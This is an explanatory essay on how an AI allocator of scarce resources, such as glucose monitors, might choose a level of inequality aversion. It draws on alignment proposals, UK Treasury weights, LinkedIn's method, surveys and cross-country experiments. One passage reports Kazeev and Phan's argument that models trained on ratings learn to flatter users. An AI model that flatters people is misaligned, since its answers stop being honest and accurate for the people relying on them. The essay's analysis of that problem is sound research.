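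Levine and colleagues accept that an AI usually can't work out the ideal agreement, so they propose shortcuts that take different amounts of effort. An AI could bring the parties together, simulate their negotiation, or apply weights on people's welfare that the parties settled beforehand. Public health bodies already negotiate such weights when they divide limited resources. Levine and colleagues suggest that counting everyone's welfare equally might be a reasonable default, though some systems may need other weights. Equal weights fit Harsanyi's view and Ruth's, since she cares only about total wellbeing. Omar would reject them because he objects to unequal wellbeing itself.

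It is hard to say who chose a benchmark of this kind, because the people who supposedly agreed to it are imaginary, and a philosopher or developer decided what they know and how they treat risk. If the real public objects, a defender can answer that the objectors are biased or badly informed. Sometimes this will be true, for instance of quick responders who demand both monitors, but the defender can give the same answer however many people object and whatever their reasons. A ministry that relied on idealised preferences would be wise to treat widespread rejection as evidence that it had made the wrong assumptions about these imaginary people.

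### Standards that come with the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences, even idealised ones, should be the target. In their view, people form preferences out of their values and the norms around them, so a preference is at best evidence of what matters. They propose that an AI with a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role, and they think developers already do this without admitting it. A company that asks raters which of two answers is less harmful wants them to apply a standard, and doesn't much care which answer they would enjoy.

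On this view, there is no general level of inequality aversion for AI to match. A system that assigned hospital beds would presumably follow the norms of triage and weigh urgency heavily, while one that divided prize money would follow the rules of the contest. A general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do, which includes recognising that some choices are hard and not pretending to know the best option. If three siblings asked it to divide an inheritance, it would probably explain how each would fare under an equal split and a split by need, then leave the decision to them.

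When a decision affects many people with conflicting interests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would base the norms on mutual agreement. They also see reasons to count some people's judgments more than others'. Developers might select raters most directly affected by a harm, partly because these people tend to know more about it. In a serious disagreement, developers might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That could protect a slow responder whom the allocator would otherwise leave at 1, but a quick responder facing a fall from 12 to 4 might object just as strongly.

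The weakness of role-based standards is that they often don't give an allocator the number it needs. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of nurses, whose training may stress holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians, who may concentrate on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Both professions accept justice as a principle of medical ethics. Yet a nurse and a physician who are both committed to justice could still disagree, with one preferring an allocation of 3 and 8 and the other an allocation of 5 and 4.

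Standards of this kind at least have identifiable authors, such as professional bodies and the communities they serve, and people who reject a standard can campaign to change it. How well this works depends on who has the time and the institutions to take part. Li warns that asking communities to articulate their own norms could make inequalities worse, because some communities have much better means of doing so than others.

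### A floor beneath everyone's preferences

Some principles are meant to hold in every role. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that the preferences people reveal often undermine the societies they say they want. Its main example from AI is flattery. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but they tend to reward agreement when they rate answers, so a model that learns from the ratings learns to flatter.

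They extend the argument to public life with survey evidence. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, and 68 percent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. These answers show that people think favouritism is common, but not that they approve of it. Stronger evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable.

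Kazeev and Phan therefore propose minimum standards that no population's preferences can override. Under their proposal, an AI should aim to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. For an allocator, this would mean correctly predicting what a monitor will do for each patient and not hiding who loses out. It would also mean refusing to move an official's cousin up the list, even where most people would expect such favours.

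None of this determines a value of ε. Kazeev and Phan mention extreme inequality as one of the failures that human values have produced, but their floor sets no limit on it. They also leave room for what they call legitimate value tradeoffs, such as economic growth against conservation, where no external benchmark shows which side is right and an AI could take either without breaching the floor. Inequality aversion seems to belong in this category, since no measurement could show that 3 and 8 is better than 5 and 4. For such tradeoffs they recommend presenting the range of reasonable views, but that doesn't settle where an allocator should send the monitors.

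Kazeev and Phan also answer the complaint that a fixed floor is undemocratic. They argue that a legitimate process does not guarantee a good result, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that what developers call aggregate preference is usually the preference of whichever raters they could afford to hire. They want developers to publish the floor with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators contest it. People who reject the floor could argue against it but not vote on it. That arrangement seems right for a ban on falsifying patients' records. Kazeev and Phan don't try to defend it for a level of inequality aversion, which would be much harder.

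### The view from everywhere

Neuman looks for impartiality in language models themselves. Rawls asked people to forget who they are behind a "veil of ignorance". Critics have long replied that nobody can, since a wealthy person, for example, has still spent a lifetime being wealthy. A language model has no class, race or childhood to forget, and its training text describes the lives of people in very different positions. Neuman therefore suggests that its judgments might approximate a "view from everywhere", which includes many standpoints rather than excluding them as Rawls did.

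This is a hypothesis, and Neuman lists less flattering explanations for a model that sounds impartial. It may be averaging the opinions in its training text, or repeating the views of educated English-speaking institutions, which produce a disproportionate share of that text. Or its developers may have trained it to talk about fairness and inclusion. To tell these explanations apart, Neuman proposes giving models invented societies whose groups have unfamiliar names, such as Orins, Belans and Taves. The researcher then substitutes real ethnic or religious labels but keeps every income and health status the same. If the model's decisions change, it is reacting to the labels. Another test makes a historically dominant group the poorest and checks whether the model identifies that group as the worst off.

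Even a model that passed would only advise. It could identify the principle behind a proposed division of monitors, or show how the division looks to each group, but Neuman insists that its recommendation cannot make the division legitimate. Authority stays with accountable institutions and the people affected, so the public prevails if it rejects the model's recommendation. This limit is sensible, and it also means that "Justice After Identity" offers an allocator more a way to examine benchmarks than a benchmark of its own.

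### A number that a government already uses

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells British officials how to assess proposals that spend public money, and it contains an explicit distributional formula. To allow for the fact that an extra pound means more to a poor household than to a rich one, officials can multiply a group's gains and losses by a weight:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

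Both incomes are household incomes, adjusted for household size and make-up. The exponent corresponds to ε. A group with half the national median income has a weight of about 2.46, so a gain of £1,000 to that group counts as roughly £2,460. For a group with twice the median, the same gain counts as about £406. This is a strong preference for the poor by the standards of Okun's leaky bucket. With an exponent of 1.3, a small transfer from one family to another with a ninth of its income is justified even if 94 percent leaks away, whereas Okun would have stopped at 60 percent.

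The Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate, from a review of international evidence, of how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. It did not get the number by asking the public how much equality they want. The declining value of extra income is Ruth's reason for redistribution, and anyone who shares Omar's objection to unequal wellbeing would want a higher figure.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement on valuing future costs and benefits, shows why the number may not suit health. The Treasury normally discounts the future by 3.5 percent a year. It includes two percentage points of that because it expects people to be richer later, so a pound will matter less to them. It drops those two points for effects on health and life, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise.

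In the supplement, the Treasury uses an elasticity of 1.0 to compare present and future but 1.3 to compare rich and poor, although both calculations involve the value of extra money to richer people. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, recommended 1.25 for both, mainly for simplicity, and put the plausible range at 1 to 1.5. Across that range, the weight for a group with half the median income runs from 2 to about 2.8. At 1.25 it would be 2.38, close to today's weight. The review's terms of reference left the Treasury free to accept or refuse the advice, and HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) includes its formal response.

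In practice the weights inform a decision but don't determine it. Officials who apply them must also present the unweighted figures, and ministers then balance both against risks, costs and benefits that nobody can price. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the stronger encouragement in the Green Book's 2026 edition to use weights where they are relevant. But an AI that followed the Green Book would still give a minister both sets of figures. A system that ranks thousands of people every week can't do that for each choice, so a minister would have to decide once, in advance, whether to follow the weighted ranking.

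Still, it is clear who chose the exponent. Civil servants adopted it in a public document, on the advice of economists and under the authority of elected ministers. Voters who dislike it can replace the government, although the exponent is unlikely to decide an election.

An official value can change when the government does, as happened in the United States. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, to allow agencies to weight benefits by income, using an exponent of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed the Office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies describe who gains and who loses separately from the main calculation, in which every dollar counts the same. An allocator tied to federal guidance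 would have had to change its ε from 1.4 to 0 after an election that was mostly about other issues. This weakens the case for using an official value because it is stable, but people who want one because it is accountable will see a new government's power to change it as an advantage.

### A company that asks its own managers

Companies can choose an ε much less formally. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes a method from LinkedIn researchers for finding out how much a decision-maker there would sacrifice for equality. The person imagines being the chief executive of a company whose website is on course for a million sessions (visits) a week, 95 percent of them from the more active half of its users. Engineers can reduce that share to 70 percent, but total sessions will fall. The person then gives the lowest total they would accept.

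The answer determines ε, because the two situations must have the same equally distributed equivalent. Someone who would go no lower than 900,000 sessions has an ε of about 0.2. An answer of 750,000 implies about 0.5, and 476,000 implies 1. An executive with the Treasury's ε of 1.3 would let the total fall to about 357,000, which suggests how demanding that value would be for a business that applied it to its own output.

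LinkedIn used the resulting measure to review its product experiments. When the company tests a feature on some users, it can compare their Atkinson index with that of a comparison group. The index is the fraction of the total that someone with the chosen ε would give up for equality. If a feature raises the index by 0.01, a person with that ε would rather lose about 1 percent of sessions than release the feature. Every month a team picked out the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and discussed them with the employees responsible. One attempt to promote a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average, but it made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Faster job alerts made engagement more equal by increasing activity most among members with weak professional networks, who were less likely to hear about openings from people they knew.

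In one respect this method is better than borrowing an official number, because the question is about what the company's decisions distribute. It also makes managers consider what they would give up for their principles, in units they care about. But the preference it measures belongs to people the company appointed, and the chief executive in the question has a business to run. A member who thinks LinkedIn gives too little weight to equality can complain or leave, but has no vote on ε and probably can't find out its value.

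## How wording and method change measured inequality aversion

Much of the spread in published values of ε for income comes from how researchers ask the question. A LinkedIn manager's answer about website sessions implies one value, but the same manager would probably have given another, perhaps very different, if asked about taxes or lotteries. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI allocator to match people's inequality aversion. Better questionnaires would help if people hold a fairly stable view that some questionnaires measure badly. But if people improvise an answer to suit each question, an allocator set to match their answers would reflect the choice of questionnaire rather than a view they already held.

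### Asking directly

Layard and Oparina's British survey used a very direct question. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov put it to 2,068 adults, a sample representative of the UK by age, gender, social grade and ethnicity. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how the rest of the population answers. They then judged how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point, depending on where that person starts. Layard and Oparina fixed the importance of a step from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents used a dial to rate each of the seven higher steps from 0 to 100. The steps start at 2 because only about 1 percent of people in Britain report anything lower.

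| Step in life satisfaction | Median importance | Importance implied by ε = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 |

An ε of 0.48 best summarises the answers. With that ε, social welfare is roughly the sum of the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction. The fit is close at both ends of the scale but less close in the middle, where the median respondent cared somewhat more about people at 4, 5 and 6 than the formula implies.

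The standard error of the 0.48 estimate is only 0.013, but it covers only chance variation in who was sampled. The estimate moves much further in Layard and Oparina's own checks. It falls to 0.39 if they include the step they had fixed at 100, and to 0.42 if they count the 353 answers of zero, which they otherwise dropped because zero has no logarithm. Using the average instead of the median gives 0.62. These technical choices could change an allocator's decisions even when the survey answers stay the same. In the glucose-monitor example, the best division changes at an ε of about 0.42, so an allocator using 0.39 would give both monitors to the quick responders, while one using 0.48 would give each group one.

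Measured inequality aversion varies even more with comprehension. Among the 21 percent who said the questions made no sense at all, ε was −0.10, a very slight preference for helping people who are already satisfied. It was 0.61 among the 27 percent who said the questions made complete sense. Similarly, ε was −0.09 for people who found the task very difficult and 0.51 for those who found it very easy.

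People who struggled with the question tended to set all the dials to about the same level. A utilitarian would do the same deliberately, so the method can't distinguish confusion from utilitarian views. Some of the 21 percent may have understood the question and thought it senseless to value one person's point of satisfaction above another's. Confusion probably explains more of the answers, since people with less education were more likely to find the question unclear. Excluding these people would raise ε to around 0.6, but it would also give educated people more influence over the result.

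The answers correlate with some things outside the survey, which they would not do if they were pure noise. People who had given money to charity had an ε of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for those who had not. Respondents under 35 had an ε of 0.55, compared with 0.36 for those over 54, and Layard and Oparina note that other researchers have found the same age difference in aversion to income inequality.

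### Asking with gambles

Four months earlier, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues had asked 300 people in Britain about the same subject and got a far more egalitarian result, reported in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025). Participants read descriptions of five lives, from person A, who loves her job and spends a lot of time with family and friends, to person E, who is too ill to work and always lonely. They typically rated the lives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for satisfaction.

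Participants then took the role of a policymaker choosing between two policies. One would give everybody the same life, such as the one rated 6. The other would give some people the life rated 8 and the rest the life rated 4. At first, one person in two would be worse off under the unequal policy. If the participant refused it, the researchers lowered this to one in five, then one in ten, and so on down to one in a million. In the gambles that did not involve death, the median participant gave a one-level drop four times the weight of a one-level rise. Such a person accepts the unequal policy only if no more than one in five people would lose by it. Altogether, 87 percent of participants were averse to inequality by this measure.

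Layard and Oparina converted these gamble results to their own scale. If a drop counts four times as much as a rise, each two-point step is worth a quarter of the step below it. The step from 8 to 10 is three steps above the one from 2 to 4, so if the lower step is worth 100, the higher one is worth 100 divided by 4 three times, which is less than 2. Other ways of averaging across participants give about 7 and 13. In their own survey, the figure is above 50. On the isoelastic function, the gamble results correspond to an ε between 1.8 and 3.5.

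Some of this gap comes from the mechanics of the gambles. If a participant refuses a one-in-two chance of a drop but accepts one in five, their limit lies somewhere between the two, so the researchers assign a middle value, at which a drop counts 2.2 times as much as a rise. If the participant also refuses one in five and accepts one in ten, the value jumps to 6.1. The gambles form a chain, so these jumps multiply. Refusing is also the cautious response to a confusing question, and someone who refuses every gamble looks extremely averse to inequality. The default answer on the dials, treating every step alike, has the opposite effect and makes someone look indifferent to inequality.

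People also tend to treat very small chances as larger than they are. Cooper and colleagues calculated the equal level of life satisfaction that people would accept in place of the actual British distribution, which averages 7.45. Depending on the version, this level was between 0.46 and 1.76 points below that average. Correcting for the typical size of this tendency reduced the gap to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. The correction is rough because the experiments behind it tested no chances smaller than one in a hundred.

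But people also have a good reason to answer the two questions differently. Layard and Oparina's dials are about whom to help, and nobody ends up worse off. Cooper and colleagues' gambles make some people's lives worse so that others' can be better, and many moral views treat harming someone as more serious than failing to help. A person could reasonably show mild inequality aversion on the dials and strong aversion on the gambles.

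Answers to the policy gambles also reflect participants' fear for themselves, since the researchers told them that the policy would affect them too, in a way they could not foresee. Participants who avoided risk in a parallel set of medical choices about their own lives tended to avoid inequality in the policy choices (correlation 0.62). If participants had been thinking only of themselves, the two sets of answers should have matched. But 73 percent were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, which suggests they were more careful with other people's lives than with their own.

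### Transfers and whole societies

Research on income shows a similar divide. Some researchers ask whether people approve of taking an amount from a richer person so that a poorer one can have part of it. According to Layard and Oparina, this usually gives an ε between 0.1 and 0.5. Others ask which of two societies is better, one richer on average or one more equal, and get values from 1 to over 3. Layard and Oparina cite the same 2010 survey study, by Pirttilä and Uusitalo, as an example of both ranges, so differences between the people surveyed can't be the whole explanation.

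The table uses Okun's leaky bucket to show how far apart these ranges are. It gives the largest share of a small transfer that someone could accept being lost on the way.

| ε | Where it falls | Giver twice as rich | Giver nine times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | low end for approving transfers | 7% | 20% |
| 0.5 | high end for approving transfers | 29% | 67% |
| 1 | low end for comparing societies | 50% | 89% |
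| 3 | high end for comparing societies | 88% | 99.9% |

Okun's own limit of 60 percent, for families with a ninefold gap in income, falls within the range for transfers, as expected, since he asked about a transfer. The highest values are hard to take literally. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite an average of 3.27 from a representative sample in Ontario. At that value, taking $1,000 from one of Okun's affluent families would count as an improvement even if less than a dollar reached a poor one. Probably few people in Ontario would have approved of this if asked directly.

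Layard and Oparina describe the divide as one between direct and indirect methods, but that does little to explain it. Part of the reason is probably that a question about a transfer shows both the waste and the person who loses money, whereas in a question about societies, nobody takes anything from anyone and the missing income appears only as a lower average. People can easily accept a society that averages 27,000 instead of 30,000 without thinking of the difference as wasted money.

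People choosing between societies also tend to imagine living in one. *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Daruvala, 2005) used choices between imagined societies and lotteries to separate the two motives. The median person's risk aversion was between 2 and 3, on the scale that other researchers often interpret as inequality aversion. Most people were also willing to pay something to live in a more equal society, so they cared about more than risk. They may also expect other benefits from equality. *Dissecting Inequality-Averse Preferences* (Bergolo, Burdin and colleagues, 2022) found stronger aversion among students who believed that inequality leads to problems such as violence and crime. Avoiding those problems is a sensible reason to prefer an equal society, but it isn't relevant to deciding how to divide two glucose monitors.

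The formula a researcher uses can widen the gap further. Suppose Priya would take 20 from a person who has 40 to help a person who has 10, as long as at least half of it arrives. If exactly half arrives, both people end up with 20. Priya finds this just as good as leaving them with 40 and 10, which implies that her ε is 1. But a researcher who used the formula for very small transfers would set 4^(−ε) equal to one half and conclude that her ε was 0.5.

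### How much may one person lose?

The mathematics makes it easy to see why Fleurbaey and Zambrano's test, in which one person loses income so that another can become limitlessly rich, may push people towards high values of ε. Carla and Ben start with the same income. When ε is above 1, the amount that a person adds to the welfare score is negative and gets closer to zero as income rises. As Ben's income grows without limit, his part of the score disappears, and Carla's part alone must equal what the two of them contributed at the start. This happens when she keeps the following share of her income:

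protected share = 2^(1/(1−ε))

At ε = 1.5, for example, she keeps only a quarter. When ε is 1 or less, she has no protection, because Ben's contribution can grow without limit.

Most people would presumably want to protect much of Carla's income. Suppose someone says that she should lose no more than a tenth of it, however rich Ben gets. This implies an ε of about 7.6, which makes a small transfer from a person who is twice as rich worthwhile even if 99.5 percent of it is lost. Hardly anyone who gave that answer would accept this implication. Either the person has not thought it through or no single ε can represent what they believe.

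The result also depends on Ben being the only person who gains. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that if two people get rich at Carla's expense, her protected share at ε = 2 falls from a half to a third. By the same reasoning, if the other 999 people in a town of 1,000 all get rich, she keeps a thousandth. A respondent who found ε = 2 reassuring in the two-person version might find it alarming in the thousand-person one. Neither version is a neutral way to ask the question, and the leaky bucket isn't either.

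Besides the standard function, Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose alternative functions that protect a larger share of a person's income the poorer that person is. These suit people who would let a rich person lose a lot for the sake of others but would not let a poor person lose much.

### What people do in games

Economists often prefer to measure inequality aversion by watching people make decisions with real money. If inequality aversion were a fixed trait, these measurements should be similar across games. Nunnari and Pozzi collected 85 estimates of the Fehr–Schmidt model from 26 articles. The average for envy, the dislike of having less than others, was 0.426, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.240 and 0.620. The average for guilt, the dislike of having more than others, was 0.290, with a 95 percent range of 0.212 to 0.366.

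With these averages, a person who is ahead would pay about 41 cents to raise the other person's earnings by a euro. A person who is behind would pay about 30 cents to reduce the other's earnings by a euro. (Nunnari and Pozzi print 74 cents for the second figure, but in the model, paying also puts the envious person further behind, which makes it less attractive.)

Individual estimates vary widely, from −0.10 to 2.03 for envy and from −2.12 to 0.80 for guilt. About a quarter of the envy estimates and a fifth of the guilt estimates are zero or negative. Chance differences in who took part explain almost none of this variation. For envy, about 89 percent of the variation is between studies and another 10 percent is between estimates within the same study. For guilt, the figures are 63 and 35 percent. Correcting for selective publication reduces the averages to about 0.1 for envy and 0.2 for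 guilt, although the test found no significant sign of such selection.

Estimates of inequality aversion differ by type of game. Envy averages 0.54 when players respond to each other's moves and 0.20 when one person chooses between allocations. Guilt shows the opposite pattern, averaging 0.07 in interactive games and 0.24 in individual choices. Nunnari and Pozzi think that envy in interactive games includes reciprocity. A player who rejects a stingy offer may dislike being behind, but may also want to punish whoever made the offer. Guilt may be stronger in individual choices because the person who decides is solely responsible for the result. The difference in envy disappears once Nunnari and Pozzi account for which other motives researchers included in their models, so modeling choices affect the estimates as well as players' behavior.

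The games are still not a good source for an AI allocator's benchmark, because an allocator receives no insulting offers, and much of what the games measure as envy may be a reaction to insults. The players were also college students in 22 of the 28 experiments.

People's behaviour in games is also a surprisingly poor guide to how they feel about unequal outcomes. *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools* (Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter, 2015) measured both in the same 717 people, who were students in Nottingham and Izmir and online workers in the United States. Participants rated how satisfied they would be with different ways of sharing the proceeds of an invention or a plot of land. They also played two games for money. In one, they could either keep 20 points and leave someone else with nothing, or choose an equal split, whose size varied. A person who switched to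 the equal split once it reached 10 points each had a guilt parameter of 0.5. In the other game, the smallest offer a person would accept measured their envy.

The correlation between stated and revealed guilt (dislike of being ahead) was 0.28, and for envy (dislike of being behind) it was 0.13. In their ratings, at least three quarters of people in each group disliked being behind at least as much as being ahead, but in the games, slightly more than half of each group showed the reverse.

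One explanation is that the ratings mean little because people give nothing up by stating a view. Another is that people understand stories about land better than they understand laboratory games. The Izmir results offer some support for this, since only 45 percent of players there made choices consistent enough to analyse. Beranek and colleagues also suggest that both methods work, but that the ratings measure an attitude while the games measure willingness to give something up to act on it.

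Evidence from spectators counts against the cheap-talk explanation. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, had people set monthly earnings between $500 and $5,700 for someone else. Some people's choices could apply to a real person, while others' were hypothetical. The two versions gave nearly identical results, and people's views were stable over time. In the 2021 version of their paper, Bergolo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave away the same average amount whether the money was real or imaginary.

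These findings are compatible with Beranek and colleagues' weak correlations. Hufe and Weishaar changed the stakes and kept the task the same. Beranek and colleagues changed the whole task, and they also studied people whose own money was involved. Giving up money is harder than approving of equality. An allocator's position is much closer to that of Hufe and Weishaar's spectators. For that role, hypothetical questions seem to work well, and surveys cost far less than paying people thousands of dollars.

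### Luck, effort and need

Unlike the studies above, which varied the method in roughly the same situation, Bergolo and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the situation. They asked first-year economics and business students at Uruguay's largest university to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild. Drawings showed each society as a ten-storey building with coins on every floor. One society had an average income of 30,000. The other was half as unequal, but in most versions the grandchild would earn less there.

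The researchers calculated γ (gamma) from the lowest income that a student would accept in the more equal society. This is the percentage by which someone's income would have to rise to make up for a 1 percent rise in inequality. Values of γ are not comparable with values of ε, because γ describes what equality is worth to one person with a known income. Students who received no further information had an average γ of 0.21, so they would give up about 14 percent of the grandchild's income to halve inequality.

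Some students also read that the grandchild's income would reflect lifelong effort, and others that it would result from luck. Those who read about luck had a γ 0.14 to 0.18 higher, a difference almost as large as the average γ. Experiments in many other countries have found a similar contrast.

Neither message had a very clear effect compared with no message. One likely reason is that 65 percent of the students who got no message already believed that income depends mostly on effort. The comparison with no message is also less reliable because the researchers excluded 531 students whose choices contradicted each other, and both messages made contradictions more common. Contradictions were about equally common under the two messages, so the comparison between the luck and effort messages is more reliable.

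The grandchild's position mattered even more. When the grandchild was at the bottom of the income scale, the typical student preferred the more unequal society, even though the grandchild would earn slightly less there. Because the grandchild's income was fixed, more equality among everyone else would not have helped a poor grandchild. The students therefore had good reason not to give up any of that small income for it.

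Often nobody knows whether a gap comes from luck or effort. Suppose two workers have earned 6 dollars between them, one of them did all the work, and a meritocratic spectator cannot tell which. If she gives everything to one of them, she has an even chance of being exactly right or wrong by 6 dollars. If she gives them 3 dollars each, she is certain to be wrong by 3. The average error is the same, so if she considers one large injustice worse than two half its size, she will split the money equally. Her choice would look egalitarian, but an ε fitted to it would reflect her uncertainty about who did the work rather than an aversion to inequality.

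If she knows who has the money but not why, she may compromise. If there is an even chance that the 6 dollars came from luck, she might leave 4.50 with the first worker and move 1.50 to the second. Another meritocrat who found the same evidence of effort more convincing would move less. Experiments with limited information suggest that such differences in belief matter, and that people with the same view of fairness and the same facts can accept very different amounts of inequality.

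ε also doesn't capture concern for basic needs. Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz (2026), in *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle*, ran five experiments with 446 people in Germany and Georgia. They separated concern for basic needs from other motives, including a general wish to help the worst-off. A substantial share of participants gave up some of their own income, and some of the total income, so that others could meet their basic needs. This held in both countries and under different payment schemes.

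Someone who cares about needs can look egalitarian in one case and anti-egalitarian in another. Suppose two people each need 10 to get by. She may prefer giving them 10 and 20 to giving them 9 and 31, although the total is 10 lower, because then both have enough. If there are only 16 to divide, she may prefer 10 and 6 to 8 and 8, because then at least one person has enough. Under any ε above zero, 8 and 8 ranks higher.

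Many people seem reluctant to give someone more than an equal share, even to meet a need. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) assigned different levels of need to members of three-person groups and observed how they shared. Many took account of others' needs, but less so as the needs grew, and their willingness dropped abruptly when meeting a need required more than an equal share. They were weighing need against equality and their own interests. Questionnaires about income can leave out this trade-off entirely. Bergolo and colleagues, for example, told students that everyone in both societies could already meet their basic needs.

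### Telling noise from reasons

One way to tell a mistake from a considered judgment is to show people both versions of a question and see whether they want to keep both answers. Bergolo and colleagues did something close to this in a follow-up with 275 students, who chose without a message and then again after messages about effort and luck. The students were still most averse to inequality when it came from luck and least averse when it came from effort. The simpler explanation is that they thought the difference was relevant, though they might have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Most people could defend this distinction if challenged, just as they could defend treating need as special or being stricter about harming people than about helping them.

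Much of the other variation would not pass such a test. Few people would defend setting every dial to the same level because they found the question confusing, or rejecting a policy because one in a million felt like one in five hundred. Nor would they want who gets a monitor to depend on how a researcher treated zeros. The gap between answers about transfers and answers about societies reflects both good reasons and errors. People may prefer an equal society because they expect it to have less crime, but they may also overlook the lost income because it appears only as a lower average. Someone who accepted a large fall in average income to make a society more equal, and then learned how much of a transfer from rich to poor they were implicitly willing to lose, might well revise their answers to both kinds of question.

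Different methods also disagree about which people are more averse to inequality. Men were more averse than women in Layard and Oparina's survey (0.49 versus 0.38). Women were more averse in Daruvala and colleagues' study, and they disliked being ahead more than men did in Beranek and colleagues' games. Daruvala and colleagues also found that left-wing voters were more averse, whereas Cooper and colleagues found no relationship with politics. The samples came from different countries and age groups, which may explain some of the disagreement, but we would expect more agreement if all these methods measured a single trait.

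The evidence gives little support to the idea that each person has a single ε that an allocator could apply to everything. It gives more support to the idea that people have fairly steady views about particular kinds of case, such as pay that reflects effort, or a patient who lacks something essential. An allocator can match those views if someone asks about the right kind of case. Before giving SAHELI an ε from a survey about taxes, its designers would do better to ask people which of two mothers a health worker should phone, given how each is doing and how much a call would help. Since a call takes nothing away from anyone, Layard and Oparina's question about whom to help is a closer model than a gamble that makes some people worse off. Asking again in a second format, with the consequences of each answer spelled out, would catch many of the errors.

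The designers may not need a very precise estimate of ε either. In the monitor example, every ε between about 0.42 and 1.8 leads to the same decision, one monitor for each group. That range includes Layard and Oparina's 0.48, the 0.61 for respondents who fully understood their questions, Priya's 1 and the Treasury's 1.3.

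## Differences between countries and cultures

Of the values in that range, 0.48, 0.61 and 1.3 all come from Britain. An allocator used in many countries needs evidence from elsewhere too. One worldwide benchmark would do little harm if people everywhere divide money in roughly the same way, but otherwise it could misrepresent whole populations, including two of more than a billion people. The most useful evidence comes from spectator experiments, because researchers can put people in different countries in the same situation and see whether they choose differently.

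### Americans and Norwegians

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden developed the design to compare the United States and Norway, two rich countries with very different welfare states, and published the comparison in 2020. Workers on an online platform completed a task. The researchers then paired them and assigned 6 dollars to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. About 2,000 people from representative samples of the two countries acted as spectators. Each could move any amount between the workers in one real pair, and the workers' pay depended on that decision.

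The researchers divided the spectators into three groups. One group learned that a lottery had determined who got the 6 dollars, and another that the money had gone to the more productive worker. The third group was also told about a lottery, but for every two dollars a spectator took from the winner, the other worker would receive only one.

Americans left more inequality than Norwegians in all three situations. People in both countries accepted much more inequality when it reflected performance instead of luck, with the average Gini coefficient rising by about 0.20 among Americans and 0.15 among Norwegians. Inequality hardly changed when half of each transfer was lost. Meritocrats made up a similar share of both populations. The main difference was that the United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. An allocator that followed a meritocratic rule would therefore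 suit about as many Norwegians as Americans, but most of the Norwegians who objected would want more equality, while most of the Americans who objected would want less.

### Sixty countries

Results from two rich Western countries can't show what a worldwide benchmark would look like. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to 60 countries with about 80 percent of the world's population. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it online in September 2026. Gallup gave the task to more than 65,000 people as part of its World Poll, interviewing at least 1,000 in each country, with about 3,600 in China and 3,000 in India. All the workers came from the same online marketplace, and the researchers adjusted the 6 dollars for prices in each spectator's country.

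Each spectator faced only one of the three situations and had only three options. The table shows these options and the resulting average Gini, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports them.

| Situation | Options (dollars for each worker) | Average Gini chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 6 and 0; 4.50 and 1.50; 3 and 3 | 0.366 |
| Merit | 6 and 0; 4.50 and 1.50; 3 and 3 | 0.678 |
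| Luck, with half of any transfer lost | 6 and 0; 3.60 and 1.20; 2 and 2 | 0.417 |

Merit increased the inequality that people left in place by 85 percent, and the cost increased it by 14 percent. In *Merit or luck?*, Mercer (2026) points out that the 85 percent is easy to misread. It compares two averages and doesn't mean that 85 percent of people supported unequal pay.

The weak response to cost is surprising, given how much economists since Okun have written about the money lost in redistribution. Leaving the payments at 6 and 0 produces a Gini of 1, so an average Gini of 0.417 means that at most 42 percent of spectators did so. At least 58 percent gave the unlucky worker something, even though half of what they took from the other worker was lost. Under the isoelastic function, applied only to these payments, a spectator would leave 6 and 0 if her ε was below about 0.27, choose 3.60 and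 1.20 if it was between 0.27 and about 1.26, and choose 2 and 2 if it was higher. Most spectators therefore acted as if their ε was above about 0.27.

Countries differed much less in their response to cost than in their views about luck. The next table shows where four of them rank, from 1 (most equal) to 60 (most unequal). The ranks come from *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), a presentation of early results. The average effect of merit changed from 0.26 in the presentation to 0.31 in the published article, so countries with similar averages may have changed places.

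| Country | Luck | Merit | Luck, with half lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 26 |
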